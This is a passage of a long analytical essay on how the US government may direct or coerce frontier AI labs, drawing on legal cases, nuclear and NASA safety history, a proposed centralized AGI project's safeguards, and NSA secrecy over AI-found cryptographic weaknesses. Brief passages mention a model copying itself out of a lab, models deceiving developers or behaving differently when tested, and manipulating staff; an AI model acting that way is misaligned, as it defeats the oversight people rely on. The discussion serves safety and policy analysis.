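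*Youngstown* protects a company's property much better than its sales to the government. Anthropic cited the case against Trump's ban, but Judge Lin rejected that claim because Anthropic had not shown that a president lacks the power to tell his own agencies what not to buy. She ruled for the company on most of its other claims, and struck down the agencies' actions because they punished speech and gave the company no hearing.

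If Congress authorized a seizure, the Fifth Amendment would still require just compensation. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled that the owner of an Omaha laundry, which the army had taken over during the Second World War, could claim compensation for lost customers as well as for the use of the building and machines. A lab's customers could leave much faster than a laundry's, so even a temporary takeover might be very expensive.

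The government might try to take only a copy of a model and leave the company alone. But the Supreme Court ruled in a 1984 case about pesticide data that trade secrets can be property protected by the Fifth Amendment, and the parameters of a frontier model are among the most valuable secrets any company has. If the government copied Anthropic's model, judges would have to decide what the company had lost while keeping its own copy. The answer would depend on who else could use the government's copy.

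Directing a lab is much cheaper for the government than taking ownership of it. The government does not have to compensate a company if it decides not to buy from that company, and it rarely has to pay for ordinary regulation, even when the rules make a business less valuable.

### Who decides when a model comes out?

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which labs can voluntarily give the government access to new models 30 days before release. Officials can use the time to test a model for dangerous abilities and to fix weaknesses in government systems that the model might help attackers find. Outsiders may learn little from these tests, especially if the results are classified.

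According to jhallard, the leading models overtake one another within weeks, so a lab that waits thirty days while its competitors release could lose customers. If every lab takes part, the delay harms each of them much less. A lab might therefore prefer a rule that binds every lab to a voluntary arrangement that its competitors can ignore.

The order does not let the government block a release. But executives at a lab that declines to take part know that the same government buys the lab's models, controls exports and can label the lab a security risk. Since February, they have also known that officials are willing to use that label against an American company.

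The Fable 5 case went further than early access, because Anthropic restricted a model it had already judged ready for the public. If competing models could do the same things, as the company said, the restriction did little for public safety while it lasted, because a determined user could use one of those instead. Officials may have known something they did not publish, but outsiders could not check.

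Informal control of this kind is harder to challenge than the designations were. Section 3252 required Hegseth to put his decision in writing. The Pentagon produced a four-page memo to support it, and Lin rejected the memo's reasoning in court. When a company agrees to a request, there may be no written decision for a judge to review and no published standard for the company to meet. A permit law would give the government more power over releases, but it could also give labs a deadline, a list of reasons and a right to appeal.

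Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, so the episode does not show that the government could keep a profitable model off the market permanently. A lab will accept a short delay to stay on good terms with Washington. If officials wanted to hold back every new model for a year, the lab would have much more reason to sue, and the government would probably need a law.

### Why refusing is harder when rivals agree

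At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favor of human responsibility for the use of force. In a memo to staff, Amodei called the deal's safety measures "safety theater".

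Google, SpaceX and others signed agreements that spring too. Under the "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth had ordered for AI contracts, Congress, the courts and the Pentagon's own lawyers set the limits on a model's use, so the permitted uses change if the law does. Anthropic wanted its two limits to hold whatever the law allowed.

A lab's refusal keeps AI out of a particular use only if every other capable lab refuses too. Anthropic kept its own product out of autonomous weapons, but the military remained free to use another lab's. Executives at other labs could see that refusing was expensive and might change little. Some of their employees disagreed, and staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

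But the same competition weakens the government's case for coercion. If several companies will supply what the Pentagon wants, it is hard to argue that national defense depends on forcing a company that refuses. Hegseth's remark about other vendors would have weakened the government's position in a Defense Production Act case. The Pentagon most needs an order when a lab has something nobody else can offer, which is also when the lab has the most bargaining power.

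Mythos gave Anthropic some of that bargaining power. Weeks after Trump said the government did not need or want the company's technology, agencies were reportedly setting up ways to use Mythos. They wanted it for cybersecurity, which Anthropic was happy to support, so neither side had to give way on the two disputed uses. A more serious test would come if the best model for directing autonomous weapons belonged to a lab that did not allow that use.

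### Would a coerced lab stay at the frontier?

The government could probably seize a finished model if Congress passed the right law. According to jhallard, this would gain it little, because other labs' private models would be better within three months, and within a year the seized model might be worse than what hobbyists can run at home. The military can often use older equipment, and a model that sorts maintenance records does not have to be the best available. A small advantage matters more in cyber operations, so the government would need the lab to keep producing new models.

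The state's ability to direct a lab without owning it depends on researchers who can leave. Even if a court orders the company to deliver a product, it cannot force them to come up with good ideas. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many senior researchers are already rich enough to ignore a pay rise. Some chose their employer because of its mission. Those who work on the model's values would probably leave first, since they would have to carry out the changes they objected to. Others might stay but stop working late.

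Much of what a frontier lab's researchers know is not written down, so a new owner would not find it in the files. Training a frontier model involves many judgments about which experiments to trust and what to do when a run goes wrong, and teams learn to make them together. Meta hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with enormous pay packages, but as of early 2026 it had not regained a place among the top American labs, according to jhallard. A government order is unlikely to assemble a leading team quickly when that much money did not.

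In the essay's scenario, the damage then spreads to the lab's finances. A few important people leave, the next model is late, and investors start to worry that the government will take what they paid for. The lab can no longer raise money for the computing it has promised to buy. Officials rescue it in return for board seats and classified work, which slow it down further. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

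This is a thought experiment, and the financial part looks less convincing after what happened to Anthropic. Investors put money into the company in May, less than three months after the president publicly attacked it, and again when it went public in November. By then, Lin's injunction had blocked some of the measures. The government had not forced Anthropic to retrain anything, so the dispute never tested how staff would respond. It does show that investors can tolerate considerable political risk in a company that is growing fast enough.

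The economist Tyler Cowen opposes nationalizing the labs. The limits on coercion support his position, because a government that already has access to the best models through contracts could lose it by taking over their makers. American officials also want to stay ahead of China, and a badly managed takeover could erase much of the American lead, which jhallard put at about seven months in early 2026.

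After an attack on the United States, or a disaster caused by AI, many researchers might accept government orders they would reject today. Scientists who would never have joined the army in peacetime moved to Los Alamos during the Second World War because they feared a German bomb. Researchers would also have fewer places to go if the government took control of every American lab at once. Foreign researchers often depend on visas, which officials could renew faster for people at cooperative companies. Such pressure might keep researchers in their jobs, but it could also persuade some of the best to leave the country.

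AI that does the research itself could weaken these limits more permanently. A lab that needs two hundred irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce. If AI did most of their work and fifteen executives supervised it, the government could focus on the executives. It can replace them through the board, investigate them or threaten them with personal liability, and it has long experience dealing with executives at defense contractors. The AI systems might also contain some of the unwritten knowledge, which a new owner could then use.

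jhallard thinks the most likely long-term outcome is that the government waits for this to happen. Nobody knew, when the essay appeared, whether automation would reach the last few dozen people whose judgment matters most. Those people would become even more important if everyone else's work could be done by machine. Waiting also has a cost for a government that distrusts the labs, because their executives would keep control while the models became more powerful. Officials who feared that more than a slower lab might act early, even if they expected to damage what they were taking.

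## How does military dependence change safety work?

A lab that depended on the Pentagon could become safer in one sense and more dangerous in another, because "safety" refers to at least three kinds of work. Accident prevention keeps a model from causing serious unintended harm, for example by escaping its developers' control. Limits on use keep people from doing harm with a model that works as designed. Reliability means the model does what a military user needs, even when its data is poor or an enemy is trying to fool it.

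| Kind of safety | Example of a failure | What a military customer probably wants |
|---|---|---|
| Accident prevention | A model copies itself out of the lab's computers | No disasters, but also quick delivery |
| Use limits | Someone uses a model to design a weapon or spy on citizens | Strict limits for others, few for itself |
| Reliability | A model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher | High reliability, if testing does not take too long |

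Use limits can conflict with what military users need. A model that refuses to help choose a target is obeying a use limit, but an officer who needs an answer will see the refusal as a malfunction. The Pentagon shut Anthropic out for insisting on its own use limits, yet the government also had the company restrict public access to Fable 5.

A military buyer may not insist on reliability. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, found that the Pentagon had sharply cut its testing of major weapons and its work on civilian harm while buying AI faster. The Pentagon may also lack the data to check a system whose supplier keeps the details secret. Some earlier purchases went badly. An Army contract for augmented-reality headsets, worth up to $22 billion, produced no effective prototype, and autonomous drones that American startups sent to Ukraine made frequent errors and were easy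 to jam.

### How the pressure would reach a lab

Military dependence affects safety work most directly through delivery dates. A researcher who finds something odd in a model two days before it is due has to persuade managers to disappoint the customer. Labs already face this pressure from commercial launches. A military date may be harder to move if troops are waiting for the model, although in peacetime the Pentagon could give a lab more time than commercial competition would.

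A lab with one dominant customer has more to lose by giving that customer bad news. Anthropic's direct sales to the Pentagon are too small for this to matter much now, but it would matter a great deal to a lab that could legally sell its best models only to the government.

Government work can also protect a company from lawsuits. In *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a Marine helicopter crash, the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about. The duty to warn encourages a company to report hazards it has found, but gives it no reason to look for more. An AI lab might not qualify, since nobody can specify precisely what a model will do. The government could still agree to cover the lab's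 losses, as it did for the companies that ran its nuclear weapons plants.

Military money can also draw researchers toward problems the military wants solved. Some researchers who object will leave, and the lab will lose people who were willing to argue with their managers.

### The nuclear weapons plants

The Atomic Energy Commission had to produce material for bombs and protect the public from the plants that made it. From 1954 it also had to promote private nuclear power while licensing the power stations. By the early 1970s critics thought it put promotion first. In hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, researchers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety rules.

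Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and created a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to license civilian reactors. But the weapons plants went to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy, which both ran the plants and judged their safety.

In 1945, the operators of Hanford's plutonium reactors processed fuel early because the army wanted plutonium quickly, and much of the radioactive iodine in the fuel went up the stacks. The iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so waiting another 24 days would have removed seven-eighths of it. Hanford released more than 700,000 curies of iodine in all, mostly in the first few years.

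In December 1949 Hanford's operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies more to test equipment for detecting Soviet plutonium plants. People living downwind did not learn of the experiment until 1986. Hanford also left 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks. The first tanks were meant to be temporary, and about a million gallons have leaked into the ground.

The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made plutonium cores for nuclear bombs. It had serious fires in 1957 and 1969, and leaking drums contaminated the soil. The FBI raided the plant in 1989. That year, Congress's auditors found that the bonuses the Department of Energy had paid Rockwell, the plant's operator, did not adequately reflect its safety and environmental problems. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. In 2016, Rockwell and its predecessor, Dow Chemical,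 agreed to pay the plant's neighbors $375 million, which their contracts let them ask the government to reimburse.

Private chemical plants also polluted heavily in those decades, so military work does not explain all of this. But the nuclear plants had a customer that needed their product urgently and was also their regulator and, in effect, their insurer. The Department of Energy could have stopped production, but that would have interrupted its own supply of weapons.

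### Challenger and Columbia

NASA is a civilian agency, but the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows how a contractor can give way to a government customer. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and NASA knew that a failed seal could destroy the vehicle. After one seal eroded in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches. The manager of the booster project then waived it for six flights in a row, and the officials in charge of launching Challenger did not know about the waivers.

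On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the seals had warmed to 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's booster officials objected strongly. Thiokol's managers conferred for about thirty minutes. One told the vice president for engineering to put on his "management hat", and the company then recommended launching. All seven astronauts died. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that Thiokol had overruled its engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer".

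The commission noted in a chapter called "The Silent Safety Program" that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference between NASA and Thiokol.

The schedule had been straining NASA for years. The agency flew nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and hoped for 24 a year by 1990, according to the commission's chapter on these pressures. Managers had cut $83 million from a $285 million budget for spare parts and other support, and technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles to get Challenger ready. Some contract workers worked 72 hours a week or more. The pressure came from commitments the agency had already made, and the commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed officials to launch that day.

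The same chapter describes a case in which the military would have received the safer product. NASA planned to carry the Centaur, a rocket stage with volatile fuel, inside the shuttle. The military version was to have extra safety features but was not due to fly for some time. NASA did not approve those features for the first two Centaurs, which had to launch civilian spacecraft in May 1986 or wait a year for the planets to line up again. After the Challenger accident, NASA set aside more than $75 million to add them.

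The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia on NASA's organization as much as on the foam that struck it. The report found that NASA had created the independent safety office the Challenger commission called for, but the office's head lacked direct authority, and safety staff still relied for money on the programs they were checking. A contract signed in 1996 then moved much of the safety work to a private company, and NASA lost many of the engineers who could have judged that company's work. Meanwhile, foam kept breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttles, and over 22 years managers came to treat this as a maintenance issue.

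The board was describing a failure of safety culture, the habits and rules that determine whether an organization reports hazards and acts on them when doing so takes time or money. It thought NASA could learn from the navy.

### Why the nuclear navy did better

The navy learned some of its own safety lessons from the loss of the submarine Thresher, which sank during a deep dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those tested were substandard, which suggests the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. The navy believes at least one gave way and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited equipment and shut down the reactor,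 and ice blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

Within two months the navy had set up SUBSAFE, a program to keep submarines watertight and able to surface in an emergency. Its rules appear in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony to Congress by the officer responsible for the program's technical requirements. Workers must record and sign for what they did, and inspectors review the records. Without these records, the navy will not certify the work, however good it was. A submarine needs certification before its sea trials, and a second review before it can operate without restrictions.

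SUBSAFE also divides responsibility among three independent offices. Program managers handle cost and schedule. A separate technical authority sets the standards, and only its experts can approve exceptions. A safety office audits everyone. The official who signs the certificate must confirm that all three offices agree and that they have discussed and resolved any dissent. Program managers therefore cannot waive the rules to stay on schedule, which NASA's booster manager did.

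Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only the Scorpion, in 1968. The Scorpion had not been certified under SUBSAFE, and Sullivan said the evidence suggested that the program would not have saved it. According to the Naval Sea Systems Command, the navy has never lost a certified submarine.

Even this program weakened for a time. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The navy discovered the problem because it had ordered an evaluation of the whole program and set up an independent office to audit it.

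Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and Department of Energy organization that runs the navy's nuclear propulsion, goes further by making its technical authority directly responsible for safety. A small headquarters staff controls the laboratories, suppliers and training. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was impressed that leaders asked for minority opinions. If nobody disagreed, management had to examine the question critically itself. The program had also taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast most deadlines. The U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) keeps the executive order that governs the program in force until the law changes, so a president cannot withdraw it alone.

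The navy has 97 reactors and more than 7,600 reactor-years of experience, according to Naval Reactors (2025). None of its ships has had a reactor accident that harmed people or the environment, according to the Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*.

This is an excellent record, but it proves less than it may seem to. Suppose accidents happen at random, at a rate of r per reactor-year. The chance of seeing none in 7,600 years is

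e^(−7,600r),

which is still 5% when r is about 1 in 2,500. American regulators require the designers of civilian reactors to show that a large meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. The navy's record alone could not prove that its reactors meet this standard, so it also needs evidence from engineering and testing. AI labs have only a few years of experience with powerful models, so they can prove much less by pointing out that no disaster has happened yet.

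The navy also had a strong reason to care about these accidents. A bad weld could sink a submarine and kill its crew, and many of the designers and managers go on the sea trials. At Hanford, the operators' haste mostly endangered workers and people living downwind, who were not the customer. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon would probably care a great deal about a model that might sabotage its own networks, and less about one that might misidentify foreign civilians.

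Independent checks seem to have helped with military rockets too. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that was under no schedule or cost pressure, verified Air Force rockets before launch. The Columbia board put the failure rate for these launches at 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the military and commercial launches used different rockets, so the checks may not account for the whole difference.

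### What has changed at the AI companies

The clearest changes so far are in the limits companies set on how their AI can be used. In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons.

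Project Maven continued without Google. According to Toh and Ayoub, the US military has used Maven software to identify targets in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine, and planned to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the project's main system through 2029. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military uses of their AI at the start of 2024, and that all four had dropped that opposition within about a year. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses that January. None of the companies depended on military money at the time. They may have hoped for future contracts, but the war in Ukraine, rivalry with China and the example of their competitors could also explain the change.

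Staff had less influence in 2026. That February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their companies to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. Both companies signed agreements with the Pentagon anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over its deal.

The best evidence of a changed research agenda comes from universities. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examined 7,187 Pentagon calls for grant applications from 2007 to 2023, using software to search and group them and then close reading of a selection. In many calls, the Pentagon offered money for "basic research", which is supposed to have no particular application in mind, but asked applicants to show how their work would serve the military. One fellowship program promised to support ambitious "blue sky" research but required it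 to relate to long-term national security needs.

The topics also changed over time. In 2016 that fellowship's neuroscience section included devices to help people recover from brain injuries. Later versions replaced this aim with connecting soldiers to AI systems. Widder and colleagues also found a recurring argument in the calls, which they call "one small problem". The funder praises an existing technique, mentions one difficulty with using it in battle, and offers money to solve that difficulty.

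Research on some of those difficulties could also help prevent accidents in civilian AI. One 2018 call for proposals described the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind today's models, and others excluded it from funding. Later calls noted that small changes in conditions could defeat these systems and that the systems offered few guarantees about their behavior. But a call for proposals shows only what an agency hopes to fund. Widder and colleagues did not examine the research that followed or the frontier labs' own contracts.

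### Is accident prevention suffering?

To find out, someone would need to compare a lab before and after it took on a lot of military work, and compare it with labs that had not. Useful measures would include the share of staff and computing that goes to preventing accidents, the time between the last safety test and delivery, how often managers waive the lab's own rules, and whether researchers' warnings ever delayed a delivery to the Pentagon. If waivers became more common just before military deadlines but not before commercial launches, that would be strong evidence that military dependence affects safety work.

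No public study has shown that military work has made a frontier lab better or worse at preventing accidents, and labs do not publish figures that would allow a comparison. The staff protests were mostly about what the military would do with the models, so they are not evidence about accident prevention.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. The company explained that stopping alone would do little good while its competitors kept going. An earlier version of its policy had already let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. Because the change came in the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum, it could easily be mistaken for a response to military pressure. For now, commercial competition looks like a bigger threat to this kind of safety commitment than the Pentagon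 does.

### Could a government project be safer?

Competition is one of the main arguments for putting frontier development under the state. If the US government ran the only American project, it could set one threshold for pausing and would not have to worry that a less careful company would overtake it. It could also protect the models better from foreign spies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* makes both points but takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* instead sets out seven safeguards that it would need:

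- Technical staff would report dangerous abilities quickly, and could formally dissent without revealing their names.
- Anyone on the technical staff could stop a training run, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people.
- A civilian-led board of experts would have legal power to block the next stage of development.
- An audit team would check that people followed the rules, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe.
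- A geopolitics division would track rival countries and prepare for crises.
- Another project would develop ways to verify international limits on AI.
- A plan for automated research would set limits on what AI systems could do by themselves.

Under the pause rules, a worried engineer would contact one designated person, who would stop the run. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the decision to the audit and risk teams within an hour. If they could not resolve the matter, it would go to the board.

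The board would also have to approve further work at several fixed points, including before the main training run, before staff used the model internally, and before it got access to more systems. At each point the technical team would have to present a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the risks were acceptable. Approval would require more than a simple majority.

These rules resemble SUBSAFE in that the team that wants to proceed must supply the proof and someone else decides whether it is good enough. They would also give the board more power than some earlier bodies had. The physicists who advised the Manhattan Project on using the atomic bomb could only make recommendations. The same is true of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee the weapons plants. The Department of Energy must respond to the Safety Board's recommendations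 but may reject them.

The comparison with submarines is weakest on how to prove safety. Engineers know what pressure a pipe joint must withstand and can test whether it does. No comparable standard exists for a model that might deceive its developers, and some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. According to the proposal itself, nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. If the board applied its rules strictly, it would probably have to stop the project for long periods.

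That would be very hard for a project whose purpose was to stay ahead of China. The government would have ended the race between American companies, but officials might accept more danger because they feared losing to another country. They might also suspect that an engineer who stopped a training run was a saboteur. Under the proposal's weaker alternative, staff could only request a pause, but a review might come too late.

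The board would judge only technical safety, not whether the military could use a model for surveillance or autonomous weapons. A project could therefore follow every rule on accidents and still have few limits on use. The president and Congress would have to set those limits.

Congress would probably find it easiest to give an AI safety board binding powers at the start, before the project had promised anyone a delivery date. Harold Gehman, who led the Columbia inquiry, expected cost and schedule pressure to return to NASA within about 18 months. According to SpaceNews, he told Congress in October 2003 that the agency needed a process for raising problems that did not rely on top managers to step in.

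## What happens to secrecy and outside oversight?

People outside an AI project can judge its safety only if they can find out what happens inside it. Frontier labs already keep most of their methods secret for commercial reasons, but they decide what to publish. Once a lab does classified work, the government decides what can be published about the work it pays for.

### How a contractor's work becomes secret

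American officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how badly its release could damage national security. The executive order behind this system covers only information that the government owns, controls or has others produce for it. If a lab discovers something with its own money on its own computers, officials normally cannot classify the discovery, however dangerous it is. A government contract changes this, because its terms set out which parts of the work are classified.

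A company can do classified work only if a government agency, or a contractor that already has clearance, sponsors it. Investigators check whether foreigners own or influence the company, and its senior managers need clearances of their own. The company must then build rooms where staff leave their phones outside and the computers have no internet connection.

Each employee doing classified work needs a personal clearance, which normally goes only to US citizens. Many leading AI researchers are foreign, so they could not get a full clearance. Employees must also have a "need to know", meaning that their job requires that particular information, so two people with the same clearance may not be free to discuss their work with each other. In an AI lab, this could stop the researcher who best understands a model's odd behavior from looking at a failure on a military network.

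These military rules would also make a lab harder to steal from, though closed networks can still be attacked. CSIS notes that the nuclear laboratories keep classified weapons systems on such networks, whereas AI training and data handling often take place on less restricted ones. OpenAI has reported breaches by intruders looking for details of its models.

### Knowledge that was born secret

Nuclear secrecy went further. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material for power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission had decided was safe to publish. Lawyers came to call such knowledge "born secret" because nobody had to classify it first. A new idea about bomb design was secret as soon as someone had it, even if that person had never worked for the government.

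*Restricted Data* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes how the Atomic Energy Act affected KMS, a private company that wanted to produce fusion power around 1970 by firing lasers at tiny pellets of fuel. The physics overlapped with that of the hydrogen bomb, so the Atomic Energy Commission treated the company's ideas as restricted data, even though they were privately funded. KMS could continue only under an agreement that put its research under the commission's rules. If Congress wrote a similar law for AI, a lab might need permission to work on its own discoveries.

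Officials sometimes suppressed information that was already public. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission made *Scientific American* cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and officials burned 3,000 printed copies, although the technical points had appeared elsewhere. Secrecy also hid misconduct. In 1947 a commission official told staff to classify documents about experiments on people if releasing them might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The 1949 radioactive release at Hanford stayed hidden for 37 years.

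The power to grant clearances also let officials decide which critics had access to secret information. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance one day before it was due to expire, which ended his role as a government adviser. An AI safety researcher with a clearance could also risk losing it by giving unwelcome advice.

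It is harder to say how much the restricted data category protected. Wellerstein criticizes the popular idea that the bomb was a single secret the country could keep or lose. The army published the general principles in August 1945, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos with full access, gave the Soviet Union much more. Few others obtained detailed weapon designs for decades, but few obtained plutonium either, so nobody can say how much secrecy limited the spread of the bomb.

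By 1979 a journalist could work out the basic idea of the hydrogen bomb from public sources. The government got an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing his article. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the injunction ended after a newspaper published similar information.

### The NSA and the academic cryptographers

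The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In the 1970s it wanted similar control over cryptography, the mathematics of codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. They had used no classified material, but the NSA regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes in Stanford Magazine.

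In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned an engineering society that was about to hold a conference on cryptography that it and the papers' authors might be breaking arms export law. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said that Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised to defend Hellman, but pointed out that the university could not go to jail for him. Hellman presented his students' papers himself to protect the students, and no one was prosecuted.

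The government has used a 1951 secrecy law against inventors. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that one of its professors, George Davida, had invented. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order under the law. If he described his invention to anyone but federal agents, he faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reasons and no end date, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). Officials withdrew the order within months, after public protests.

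Inman then sought a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, but Congress had no interest in passing one. In December 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) examined secret patents, cryptography and restricted data in one report. Diffie and Landau (2002) call the attempt to make cryptography classified from its creation "a dramatic failure". Diffie was on the winning side of the dispute, but the outcome supports that judgment.

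The NSA got a voluntary system. Authors could send the agency their papers when they submitted them to a journal, and it would explain any objection as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, only two of them chosen by the NSA's director. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and the authors settled both cases amicably. Davida, who sat on the committee that designed the system, voted against it because he expected voluntary review to lead to compulsory review. The system stopped working after about a decade, as businesses found more uses for encryption.

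The NSA had more success with methods that drew less attention. It reviewed applications for government research grants and influenced the technical standards that companies followed. It tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key in a new national encryption standard from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so removing eight made it 256 times easier to try them all. Inman said publicly in 1979 that claims of NSA tampering were "totally false". Decades later, after seeing foreign spies steal parts of the F-35's design, he said that if he had the decision again, he would want to know how soon strong encryption could protect private companies.

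### The request of 2026

AI has made the dispute urgent again. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model (Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026)). One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither threatened any system in use. Publication let outsiders check the work. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone could run the code for the HAWK attack and see whether it recovered the keys.

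The labs told the government privately about later, more dangerous findings. The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Sources told Reuters that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had practically stopped in November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). But it was unclear whether every lab had agreed to pause, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

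On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause, and they cited the argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

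That argument came from Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose an attack on a working system, but opposes slowing the research. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed. She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but most cryptographers without one would agree with her about why people trust ciphers.

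The NSA is considering measures beyond a pause, according to Geo News: security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography, a first look at important findings, and limits on how customers can use AI to search for weaknesses. Some foreign cryptographers might then lose access to their own work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian objected that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", but Sam Altman said the government was right to decide who sees what in this field.

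One source complained that Anthropic had lost nearly two months when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The complaint overstates the loss, because the company paused one kind of research and kept developing its models. But if Chinese researchers found the same weaknesses during the pause, American defenders would have had less time to prepare.

The NSA has a better case for secrecy now than it had in 1977. Hellman was publishing a new way to protect messages, which helped businesses as soon as they adopted it. Publishing a weakness in an existing cipher helps attackers until everyone has replaced it, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their systems to the new standards until the first half of 2027. The NSA also publicly urged a faster move on December 2, the opposite of what it did when it asked IBM for a shorter key. But the NSA also breaks codes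 and could exploit a weakness before warning anyone, so it should not be the only one told first.

The labs are also easier to restrain than the professors were. Hellman wanted to publish, had tenure, and had newspapers on his side. A lab loses little by keeping a finding to itself, and it wants to stay on good terms with a government that buys its models and can restrict them. The voluntary system of the 1980s also let researchers appeal, and nobody has described an appeal process for the labs. Wallerstein thought the review had worked partly because only a few dozen people worked in the field and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. Anyone with access to a good enough AI model could soon produce that many results in a week.

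VandeHei reports that the government's hidden role extends beyond cryptography. He says the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the caution. But a lab's competitors and customers cannot tell whether officials treated it fairly if they do not know that officials intervened.

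### When the supplier cannot see what happened

Secrecy can also keep a lab from learning what its product did. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The agencies had months to remove it. Palantir's Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

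Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

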